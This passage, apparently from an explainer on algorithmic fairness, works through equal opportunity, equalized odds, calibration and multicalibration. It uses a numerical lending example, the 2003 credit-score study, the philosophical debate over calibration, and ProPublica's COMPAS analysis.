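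The June 2026 opinion matters less for this claim than for one about race, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination aside. It did so because courts review distinctions by age less strictly than distinctions by race. The plaintiffs still face other obstacles. Under the age law, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under that law, although neither decision binds the court in California.

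## Equality of opportunity: equal error rates

Demographic parity does not distinguish loans to people who would repay from loans to people who would default. Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing only people with the same outcome. Their criterion of *equal opportunity* requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. *Equalized odds* adds the same requirement for people who would default.

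Our lender fails both, because it approves 67.5% of repayers in A and only 45% in B. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would pass both, whatever the base rates, because it would approve every repayer and no defaulter.

When a court's score predicts reoffending, Y = 1 is the bad outcome, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates. People who would not reoffend must face the same chance of detention in each group. The news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that the COMPAS risk score wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in *Algorithmic Fairness*. According to Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, a 2019 Idaho bill that did not pass would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates.

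### Who pays for the lender's uncertainty

Half the applicants in the middle band would repay, but the lender can't tell which half. Under its original rule, it refuses them all, so those who would repay miss out on loans because the lender lacks information. Hardt and colleagues think the lender should bear the burden of this uncertainty, because it can invest in better information and the applicants can't.

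Small groups are a particular concern because a lender may not find it worthwhile to learn how to judge a group that brings in little business, and can simply refuse most of its members. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in that group as in every other group. If the lender can't tell who would repay, it will also approve more people who default, which gives it a reason to improve its predictions.

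### Choosing a threshold for each group

The method starts with the lender's existing score. For each group, an analyst tries every threshold, records the false and true positive rates, and plots them as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Our lender has only three bands, so each of its curves has four corners.

| People approved | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
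|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top band | 11.25% | 67.5% | 3.3% | 45% |
| Top and middle bands | 55% | 96.7% | 32.5% | 88.75% |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lender can reach any point on the straight line between two corners by approving part of a band by lot.

For equal opportunity, the analyst picks a true positive rate and finds the point on each curve at that height. At 67.5%, the lender keeps its rule for A. In B it needs to approve 270 of the 400 repayers, but only 180 of them are in the top band. It gets the other 90 by approving 180 people chosen by lottery from the middle band, where half of people repay. That makes 380 approvals in B, with a false positive rate of 18.3% and a precision of 71%. With a finer score, the lender would set a lower threshold for B instead of using a lottery.

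The 180 extra loans lose 1 each on average, so the lender's profit falls from 390 to 210. The lender could instead meet the criterion by lowering A's rate to 45%. It would then approve only 300 people from A's top band and make a profit of 300. This is levelling down, since nobody in B gains from it.

It also weakens the argument about incentives. Suppose the lender could read bank statements from B's middle band and learn exactly who would repay. With no fairness criterion, it would lend to all 175 repayers in that band, and its profit would rise by 175. If a regulator held both true positive rates at 67.5%, the lender could replace the 180 loans it made at random with 90 loans to people it knew would repay, and its profit would rise by 270, from 210 to 480. But if the regulator required only that the rates be equal, the lender would start from the levelled-down profit of 300, and its profit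 would rise by 180, hardly more than with no criterion.

Once the lender had the information, strict equality would also require it to turn away 85 people in B who it knew would repay, because approving them would raise B's rate above A's.

### Equalized odds and the need for lotteries

Equalized odds is harder to meet because both groups have to be at the same point, with the same true and false positive rates. Two ordinary thresholds will do this only where the two curves meet. But a lender can reach any point below a group's curve by adding more randomness, so it can use any point on or below both curves. The best of these points are on whichever curve is lower, so the system performs only as well as the score does for the group that is harder to predict at that point.

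For our lender, the lower curve at first belongs to A. Its line rises from zero with a slope of 6, because A's top band contains 67.5% of A's repayers and 11.25% of its defaulters. B's line through the middle band has a slope of 1.5. With x as the false positive rate and y as the true positive rate, the two lines are

A: y = 6x

B: y = 0.40 + 1.5x.

The curves cross at x = 8.9% and y = 53.3%. To reach this point, the lender approves about 356 of A's 450 top-band applicants, chosen at random, along with all of B's top band and about 67 people from B's middle band. The curves cross twice more at higher rates, but the lender would earn only 40 at one of those points and lose 489 at the other.

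| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | True positive rates (A, B) | False positive rates (A, B) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 450 | 200 | 67.5%, 45% | 11.25%, 3.3% | 390 |
| Equal opportunity at 67.5% | 450 | 380 | 67.5%, 67.5% | 11.25%, 18.3% | 210 |
| Equal opportunity at 45% | 300 | 200 | 45%, 45% | 7.5%, 3.3% | 300 |
| Equalized odds | 356 | 267 | 53.3%, 53.3% | 8.9%, 8.9% | 267 |

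The equalized-odds rule would be hard to explain to the people affected. The lender would refuse about 94 top-band applicants in A, of whom 85 would have repaid, while lending to people in B who are much less likely to repay. Precision would be 90% in A and 80% in B, an example of the wider conflict between equal error rates and calibration.

If the lender had kept only its original yes-or-no decisions, it could still apply the method by reversing some of them at random. It would approve about 317 people in A and add about 38 of the 800 people it had refused in B. Some of those 38 would come from the bottom band, because the lender could no longer tell the bands apart. Its profit would be 238, compared with 267 when it uses the score.

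Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting a score in this way costs nothing in principle. If the original score is the most accurate one possible, no other rule that meets the criterion does better than the best adjusted rule, even if a developer retrains the whole model. For a less accurate score, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the extra loss is at most

2√2 × d,

where d measures how far the score is from the best one. To find d, an analyst takes the repayers and the defaulters in each group separately and looks for the largest difference, at any threshold, in the share of people that the two scores put above it. If d is 0.01, the extra loss is below 0.03.

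The result compares only rules that meet the criterion, so a weak score can still give a poor rule. Hardt and colleagues recommend collecting better features and more data first, and adjusting the thresholds when that is no longer possible. The adjustment requires accurate records of who repaid and each applicant's group when the decision is made. If A and B were races or sexes, a US lender could not lawfully make this adjustment.

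### The 2003 credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested five rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had compiled for a report to Congress. The scores ranged from 300 to 850, and the data covered four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

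Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a loan at the best rates, and 18% of people with that score later defaulted on some account. The researchers therefore imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, which makes a bad loan about 4.6 times as costly as a missed good one.

| Rule | How the lender sets its thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Separately for each group, where 82% do not default | 100% |
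| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone, where 82% do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people under the first two rules. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Equal opportunity removed it and cost less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

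Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people. The lender can use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity but not under equalized odds, because using it would give white defaulters a lower chance of a loan than defaulters in other groups. Under equalized odds, the lender became more cautious overall, and non-defaulters of every race had a slightly harder time getting a loan.

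For our lender, the most profitable versions of the last three rules rank in the same order, earning 77%, 68% and 62% of its maximum profit. Equal opportunity never costs a lender more than equalized odds, because equalized odds requires equal opportunity plus a second condition. The rank of demographic parity depends on the data.

The percentages are better as an illustration than as an estimate of what a bank would lose. Only about 2% of people with a score of 620 would default on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues instead counted defaults on any account, partly because the higher rate made the differences between the rules easier to see.

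### Unequal error rates under a single standard

Corbett-Davies and Goel object that two groups can have different error rates even when a decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard. They think fairness depends on decisions at the margin, meaning those near the threshold. On this view, a lender is fair if the riskiest person it approves in group A is about as risky as the riskiest person it approves in group B. Error rates also count people far from the threshold, so they change with the mix of high-risk and low-risk people in each group. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*.

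Our lender's true positive rates, for example, differ only because a larger share of A's repayers are in the top band. We can check this by taking 200 top-band, 350 middle-band and 200 bottom-band applicants from each group, who repay at the typical rate for their band. Each sample then contains 375 repayers, of whom the lender approves 48%. The false positive rates are also equal, at 5.3%.

Error rates can differ between groups even when the base rates don't. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten people have coins with a 60% chance and ten have coins with a 40% chance. Ten of the 20 coins in each room land heads.

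The best strategy is to predict heads whenever the label is above 50%. This correctly identifies nine of the ten heads in room A but only six of the ten in room B. It also wrongly predicts heads for three of the ten tails in A and four in B. The error rates differ because the coins in room B are harder to predict, not because anyone has treated the people there unfairly.

Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from Broward County, Florida, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent crime. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so a court detains anyone with a risk above 25%. Given that trade-off, the best way to equalize false positive rates would be to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (The paper reverses these two figures, but its argument works only in this order.)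 The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. This would harm white defendants and might also harm Black residents, since people who commit violent crimes mostly harm others in their own community.

Loans have a similar problem, because a default also harms the borrower. Of the 180 extra people in B who get loans under equal opportunity, 90 repay and 90 default. Whether B gains as a group depends on how much a default damages the borrower's finances and future credit.

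Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the idea that unequal error rates come from having worse information about one group. In Broward County, the chance that the score ranked a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, yet Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. The researchers then deliberately made the score less accurate for Black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk defendants and giving them all their average score. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell, and it matched the rate for white defendants once the chance of a correct ranking had dropped to 57%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

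Similarly, if our lender knew nothing about applicants except their group, it would refuse everybody, since 60% and 40% are both below its 75% threshold. The true positive rate would then be zero for both groups. The rates would also be equal if the lender could predict perfectly. The gap appears between these two extremes, so a lender with a smaller gap does not necessarily have better information.

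An organization can also change its error rates without changing how it treats anyone. If our lender advertised to reliable borrowers and attracted 200 more top-band applicants from B, its true positive rate in B would rise from 45% to 62%, but it would still refuse the same 220 repayers.

Better predictions should eventually reduce both problems. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measured how much classifiers wronged individuals in this sense. On simulated data, the amount stayed close to the classifier's error rate. Adding group fairness constraints tended to increase the amount. In one dataset, a constraint meant to give both groups the same share of mistakes among the people selected raised that share in both.

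### What remains of the case for equal error rates

One reply is that racial groups differ from the rooms in Hedden's example. His people got their coins at random, whereas past exclusion may have put more of B's repayers in the middle band. *Algorithmic Fairness* surveys several versions of this point. Grant calls it "evidentiary unfairness" when disadvantaged people who would repay lack the features that would prove it, perhaps because they live in a poor neighbourhood where many others default. Lazar and Stone object when a model predicts worse for a disadvantaged group and its developer could fix this without unreasonably harming other groups.

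Lazar and Stone's standard seems more useful than strict equality because a developer can meet it only by improving predictions for the disadvantaged group, not by worsening them for everyone else.

Other defenders treat unequal error rates as a warning sign. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. A court that wrongly detains many people to avoid wrongly releasing a few has made a moral choice, which should be the same for every group. But the ratio also depends on base rates, so a difference between groups is a reason to suspect unfairness, not proof of it. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. Hardt and colleagues also say that their test can't prove a system fair or unfair. Their two indistinguishable scenarios show that the same correction can remove profiling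 in one case and introduce a preference in another.

Hedden concludes from his example that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness might require. Hellman had argued a year earlier that measures like calibration are poorly suited to assessing fairness, because equal predictive accuracy bears on what to believe about a person, while fairness mostly concerns how to act. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration is enough to make a process unfairly biased, and doubts that we should judge algorithms differently.

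Corbett-Davies and Goel seem right that the 22.5-point gap doesn't show that our lender holds B to a stricter standard. But this doesn't fully answer Hardt and colleagues, who object that applicants who would repay bear the burden of the lender's uncertainty even when both groups face the same standard.

But this complaint applies to A as well. Each group has 175 repayers in its middle band, and under equal opportunity at 67.5% the lender approves 90 of those in B and none in A. If the only aim were to relieve people of the lender's uncertainty, the lender could split the 180 extra loans evenly between the two middle bands at the same cost, and the true positive rates would be 75% in A and 56% in B. Giving all 180 extra loans to B requires a reason specific to B, such as past exclusion or a greater need for credit.

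*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (Ramnarayan, 2018) develops the second reason. A wrongful refusal usually hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one, so equal error rates can still harm a poorer group more. Ramnarayan proposes weighting each wrongful refusal by its effect on the applicant. Economists can estimate this effect from how much an extra dollar is worth to people at different incomes.

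Suppose a refusal does 1.5 times as much harm to a repayer in B as to one in A. The lender wrongly refuses 32.5% of A's repayers, so to equalize the average harm to repayers it could refuse only 21.7% of B's. It would have to approve 267 people from B's middle band, and its profit would fall to 123. By the same reasoning, the calculation should include the harm of defaults, which may also be greater for poorer borrowers, and including it could justify fewer of these loans.

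### What philosophers mean by equality of opportunity

Hardt and colleagues named their criterion after an ideal that philosophers have understood in several ways. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) sets out the main versions and matches them to the statistical criteria.

*Formal* equality of opportunity means that positions are open to everyone and that selectors consider only relevant qualifications. Our lender's original rule meets this standard because it ignores group membership and uses one threshold. An employer that requires a degree also meets it, even if prejudice has kept many women out of university.

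The philosopher John Rawls argued for a stronger principle, that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. *Luck egalitarians* go further and want to remove the effects of all circumstances that people didn't choose. The economist John Roemer turned this into a workable rule by comparing people with others in the same circumstances. If being born into one group makes some achievement harder, a person's rank within that group may reflect their effort better than the achievement itself.

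Heidari and colleagues give an example with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If sex is the circumstance and education counts as effort, the Rawlsian version gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. Under Roemer's version, Alice has the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their own sex. Bob may get a worse job than Alice, because he has less education than Ben.

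If we treated the lender's score as effort, a rule based on rank would approve the top 45% of each group. That is the same as the demographic parity rule that adds 250 loans in B's middle band.

To connect these ideas to predictions, Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as

u = a − d,

where a is the benefit the person actually gets and d is the benefit they deserve, based only on things for which society holds them responsible. The Rawlsian version requires u to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same d. The statistical criteria then follow from different choices of d.

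| Assumption about what people deserve | Criterion that follows |
|---|---|
| Everyone who would repay deserves a loan, and nobody else does (d = Y) | Equalized odds |
| Everyone is equally deserving (d is the same for all) | Demographic parity |

Equal precision fits the luck-egalitarian version instead, if the prediction measures what people deserve and the outcome is the benefit they receive. Heidari and colleagues use drunk driving to show that risk can be a sensible measure of what people deserve. The law punishes equally risky drunk drivers alike, although only some of them crash.

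A person who supports equalized odds on these grounds has to believe that applicants are fully responsible for whether they would repay. Someone who defaults because they lost a job and had no relatives to help counts the same as someone who never meant to pay. Heidari and colleagues warn that recorded outcomes may reflect past injustice, and that nobody should use equalized odds for this purpose without checking the assumption. Evidence from the United States gives a reason to doubt it, since children who moved at a younger age to places where people pay on time were more likely to pay their own bills as adults.

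Rawls's principle also applies much earlier in life than a loan application. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) summarizes it as the view that equally talented babies should have equal life prospects, which requires fair access to schooling and other ways of developing talent from childhood on. Machine learning researchers have reduced this to a rule for judging adults when they compete. A lender can meet that rule while the groups' chances of becoming able to repay remain as unequal as before.

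Suppose a large employer closes and half of B's repayers can no longer repay. To keep B's true positive rate at 67.5%, the lender has to approve 135 repayers in B instead of 270. The lender still satisfies equal opportunity, although half as many people in B get a loan they can repay.

The criterion also applies to only one decision at a time. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, notes that race and gender can limit people's access to jobs, education, credit and housing simultaneously. A person might face a small disadvantage in each, and no single audit would measure the total. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) criticizes formal fairness criteria for considering a single decision procedure in isolation, and argues for a substantive approach that also considers the inequalities around it. For our lender, that could mean asking why fewer people in B can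 repay, as well as where to set the threshold.

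## Calibration: making a score mean the same in every group

Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome, which the lender doesn't know when it makes a decision. Calibration compares people with the same score, which it does know. A score is *calibrated within groups* if, for every score s,

P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A) = P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, B) = s.

Our lender's score passes, so a loan officer can read it without asking which group an applicant belongs to.

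*Sufficiency* drops the "= s" at the end. People with the same score must have the same chance of repaying in both groups, but the score needn't equal that chance. If the lender labelled its top band 80% instead of 90%, the score would still be sufficient but no longer calibrated. The lender could fix this with one conversion table for everybody. A failure of sufficiency is more serious, because the lender would need a different table for each group. The COMPAS scores that overstated women's risk failed sufficiency, so a court would have to know a defendant's sex to read the score correctly.

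A calibrated score doesn't guarantee *equal precision*, which our lender loses as it lowers its threshold.

| Who the lender approves | A: approved | A: repay | A: precision | B: approved | B: repay | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top band | 450 | 405 | 90% | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Top and middle bands | 800 | 580 | 72.5% | 550 | 355 | 64.5% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

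Precision is an average over everyone above the threshold. In the second row, 56% of those approved in A come from the top band, compared with 36% in B. The gap in precision can be much wider. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* constructs a case with base rates of 80% and 20% in which every score is correct but precision is 95% in one group and 56% in the other.

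Requiring equal precision can also make the lender stricter with B. In the second row, the lender could raise B's precision to 72.5% by approving only 156 of B's 350 middle-band applicants. It would then refuse 194 people in B while approving everyone in A with the same score.

### Why ordinary training produces calibrated scores

Developers usually train a model to minimize its prediction errors, without any fairness requirement. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) show in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that this tends to produce calibration within groups.

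Suppose a model gives a score of 70% to some members of B, but only 60% of them repay. Lowering their scores to 60% would reduce their average squared error by 0.1², or 0.01. If the model can distinguish these people from others, training it to predict more accurately will therefore lower their scores.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a limit on how badly calibrated an accurate model can be. The calibration gap is the average distance between people's scores and the actual rate for members of their group with the same score. For squared error,

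calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess error),

where the excess error is how much worse the model does than the best possible score based on all the features and group membership. If the excess error is 0.0001, the gap is at most 4 percentage points.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up a share q of the population, the limit is 2 × √(excess error / q). With the same excess error, the limit is about 3 points for a group that is half the population and 20 points for one that is 1%.

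The researchers tested this on census data for 48,842 people, using a standard logistic regression model to predict who earned more than $50,000. The scores were close to calibrated by sex and by race, and only slightly less so when the model didn't have the group as an input. They were also close to calibrated for groups that nobody had chosen in advance, such as people of a particular age or of a particular race and sex.

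Calibration can still fail if the model is too simple, if there is too little data, or if group membership helps predict the outcome and the other features don't reveal it. The last reason probably explains why COMPAS scores are miscalibrated for women. But a developer's report that a well-trained model is calibrated by race mostly confirms that the training worked. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only for someone who already expects ordinary machine learning to be fair, given enough data.

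### A calibrated score that ignores most of the evidence

Although an accurate score must be nearly calibrated, a score can be calibrated and still be very inaccurate. Liu and colleagues call a score "pathological" if it gives everyone their group's average, which for our lender would be 60% in A and 40% in B.

A lender can do much the same with neighbourhoods. Suppose our 2,000 applicants live in two districts, East and West, and groups A and B repay at the same rate within each district. The lender ignores its credit records and gives each applicant the average repayment rate for their district as a score.

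| District | A: applicants | A: would repay | B: applicants | B: would repay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 600 | 456 | 100 | 76 | 76% |
| West | 400 | 144 | 900 | 324 | 36% |

Both scores are correct in both groups. The lender breaks even at 75%, so it approves everyone in East and no one in West.

| | Score from credit records | Score from district |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated within groups | Yes | Yes |
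| Selection rates (A, B) | 45%, 20% | 60%, 10% |
| True positive rates (A, B) | 67.5%, 45% | 76%, 19% |
| Precision (A, B) | 90%, 90% | 76%, 76% |
| Mean squared error | 0.146 | 0.214 |
| Profit | 390 | 28 |

The gap in selection rates doubles from 25 points to 50. The lender refuses 135 of the 200 people in B's top band because of where they live, but only 60 of the 450 in A's. An auditor who checked only calibration and equal precision would still pass the lender.

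A lender that cared only about profit wouldn't choose this score, but one that wanted to exclude B might. A lender could also end up with such a score through neglect. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender whose algorithm concentrates on learning about richer communities, where it can make more money, and gives everyone in a poor community the same low score.

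District averages aren't always calibrated within groups. In the earlier example of a city divided into north and south, everyone in the north scored 58%, but 60% of A's northern residents would repay and only 40% of B's. A lender could restore calibration by averaging each group separately in each district, but this would require using group membership and would still ignore everyone's credit record.

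### Multicalibration

An auditor could find the flaw in the district score by checking people in West with good credit records, who score 36% but repay at a rate of 90%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose running this kind of check on a very large number of groups at once, which they call *multicalibration*. The developer chooses groups that a simple calculation can pick out from the data, such as every combination of four attributes. The groups can overlap, and they don't have to involve race or sex.

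The score must be approximately calibrated in every group. With a tolerance of α, the average chance of repayment among people in a group who have the same score must be within α of that score. The definition allows exceptions for a fraction α of each group's members, because some scores will belong to too few people to check.

The method repairs a score step by step:

1. Start with any score, even 50% for everyone, and sort people into narrow score ranges.
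2. Take one group and one score range, and compare the average score of the people in both with the share of them who repaid.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, move all of those people's scores by the difference.
4. Continue through the other groups and score ranges, and start again whenever a repair has changed something, since fixing one group can upset another.
5. When no sizeable error remains, give everyone in the same score range the same score.

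If the collection includes the three bands of the lender's credit records, five repairs are enough to correct the district score.

| District and credit band | People | District score | Actual repayment | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, top | 455 | 76% | 90% | +14 points |
| East, middle | 245 | 76% | 50% | −26 points |
| West, top | 195 | 36% | 90% | +54 points |
| West, middle | 455 | 36% | 50% | +14 points |
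| West, bottom | 650 | 36% | 10% | −26 points |

The lender is back to its original score, with selection rates of 45% and 20%. Multicalibration has removed the 25 points of the gap that came from ignoring credit records. The remaining 25 points come from real differences between the groups in credit records and repayment.

The loop ends because every repair brings the scores closer to people's true chances. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add up the squared distances between the two and show that each repair reduces the total by at least a fixed amount. The total can't fall below zero, so the number of repairs is limited. For the same reason, multicalibration loses almost no accuracy. A developer can start from the best available model and end with a mean squared error at most 6α higher, and any large change to the scores makes them more accurate.

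The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by four of them. The data required grow only with the logarithm of that number, but the basic method has to check each group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a general shortcut would also solve a learning problem that computer scientists consider very hard. Repeatedly checking repairs against the same records can also make chance patterns look like errors, so the researchers add random noise to the checks.

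They also say that multicalibration does not address unfair data. If the credit bureau fails to record some repayments in B, the loop will make the score match the faulty record. And if all a lender knows about people in a poor community is that they live there, it cannot divide them into smaller groups to check.

### Multicalibration in 2026

According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), halving the multicalibration error takes about eight times as much data, and no method can improve on that rate. An earlier method achieved the same rate, but it had to go through every group and gave randomized scores. The paper's method uses a learning algorithm to search for errors and, under a mild assumption, gives each person a fixed score. The paper also finds that measuring how far an existing score is from multicalibration can take more computation than learning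 a new multicalibrated score. An outside auditor may therefore have a harder job than the developer.

It is less clear that developers need the separate repair stage. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes earlier benchmark tests in which ordinary calibration sometimes gave better multicalibration than setting aside part of the data for repairs. This fits the finding that ordinary training already achieves much of the multicalibration. The paper also notes that the repair loop is sensitive to how finely the developer divides the scores.

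*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in which applicants arrive one at a time. Its method starts with one range of scores, from 0 to 100%, and splits a range in two once enough predictions have fallen in it. A range half as wide needs four times as many predictions before it splits, so the scores become finer only where there is enough data to support them.

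Multicalibration may also help a lender that moves into a new region with a different mix of applicants. A score that is correct for many small groups can remain correct when the proportions of those groups change, as long as people in each group behave as before. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) discusses this use but says researchers still need to work out more generally when the guarantee holds.

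### Hedden's case for calibration

Hedden thinks calibration may be the only statistical criterion that fairness requires. He bases this view on an example in which people in two rooms have labelled coins. The predictor uses only the label on each person's coin, never the room, and no other predictor could be expected to do better.

If this predictor is fair, no criterion it violates can be necessary for fairness. Hedden checks eleven criteria, and the predictor violates ten of them, even though half the coins in each room land heads. Precision, for example, is 75% in room A and 60% in room B. Among people whose coins land heads, the average score is 69% in A and 52% in B. The predictor satisfies only calibration within groups, because each score is the coin's true chance of landing heads.

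One example can't show that a criterion is necessary for fairness, so Hedden gives a separate argument for calibration. If the same score meant a higher risk in one group than in the other, a decision-maker who relied on it would be treating people differently because of their group. He still says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary, and he doesn't think it is sufficient.

The argument can also count against blindness. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. A score then has to use the room to be calibrated in both. Hedden is inclined to say that if calibration and blindness conflict, fairness doesn't require blindness.

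### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label describes that coin alone and could be worked out by tossing it many times. A court can't release the same defendant repeatedly to work out a score, so it has to rely on what other defendants did.

Viganò and colleagues compare two ways of pricing car insurance. One model uses only a driver's own record, while the other also uses the records of people of the same age and sex. A careful driver can complain that the second model makes them pay for how other people drive. Viganò and colleagues think people have a right to be treated as individuals, although other considerations can outweigh it. Predictions based on other people's records might then be fair only if the harm from mistakes is in proportion across groups, and equalized odds might be part of that requirement.

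This is a possible reason for equal error rates, but they don't claim to know which criterion is right. The complaint about being judged by other people's behaviour also applies to everyone the lender scores, in both A and B, and equalizing the error rates wouldn't remove it. Hedden also has a partial answer. He imagines real people with calibrated risk scores, which could come from other people's data, and assigns them to the rooms at random. The error rates can still differ between rooms, but it seems wrong to say that anyone is treated unfairly because of their room.

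But nobody is assigned to a race at random. If B's base rate is 40% because of past exclusion, a calibrated score accurately reflects the result of an injustice, and a lender that acts on it may help the injustice continue.

Hellman distinguishes between what to believe about people and how to treat them. A score may be right about an applicant's chances without settling whether the lender should refuse them. Hedden accepts much of this. He thinks the prediction should stay accurate and the remedy should usually come from somewhere else, such as tax policy, reparations or a different threshold for each group. That is sensible if someone is going to provide the remedy. He admits that this may be politically impossible, and that the people who build a score often have no power over anything else.

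### Which groups must a score be calibrated for?

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) questions the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups and not for others.

In Hu's example, everyone has a score of 80%. The outcome occurs for 80% of people in each racial group (Black and white) and each age group (20 and 35), but for 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman, and 70% of people like her have the outcome. Calibration by race suggests that her chance is 80%, but there is no reason to think race is the right group to use. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right group the *reference class problem*.

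Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, because for any other predictor we could define a group made up of the people it gets wrong. Multicalibration reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. The district score of 36% in West is correct on average for both A and B, but that doesn't help someone there who has an excellent credit record.

Other philosophers doubt that every failure of calibration is unfair. Benjamin Eva gives an example in which a score of 5% overstates the risk of older drivers more than that of younger ones, while another score errs in older drivers' favour. The errors cancel out, so he thinks the system is fair to both age groups. Hu replies that this doesn't help the older drivers whose risk the system overstates. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, argue that whether a violation is unfair depends on how the quality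 of the scores affects people's welfare in each group, and describe one violation that is unfair and one that isn't.

Hedden is most convincing about the criteria he rejects. His coin example makes it hard to maintain that unequal precision or unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. His case for calibration is weaker because it depends on which groups we check. That case is strongest when a decision-maker knows that a score overstates one group's risk and could correct it, but still applies the same threshold to everyone, as a court does when it detains women on uncorrected COMPAS scores.

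## Working out which criteria can hold together and choosing among them

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk score was biased against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Both sides calculated their figures correctly from the same data, and researchers soon proved that no realistic score could have met both sides' standards of fairness.

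### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). Its reporters kept the 11,757 people with a pretrial assessment and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of it. They had at least two years of records for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

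| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Rated higher risk but not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Rated low risk but arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often.

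Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of racial bias. The company pointed to precision, which is similar for the two races but slightly higher for Black defendants. Other researchers checked calibration and found that the same score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races.

ProPublica and Northpointe were dividing the same mistakes by different totals. The 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly rated as higher risk were 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the Black defendants rated higher risk. The 349 white defendants wrongly rated as higher risk were 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend and 41% of the white defendants rated higher risk. ProPublica replied that Northpointe was viewing the score as its customers, mainly judges, would, and that the score looks very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future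 criminal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that a large gap in error rates between Black and white defendants remained when only scores of 8 or more counted as high risk. This was a stricter cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. Among people who were not arrested again, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

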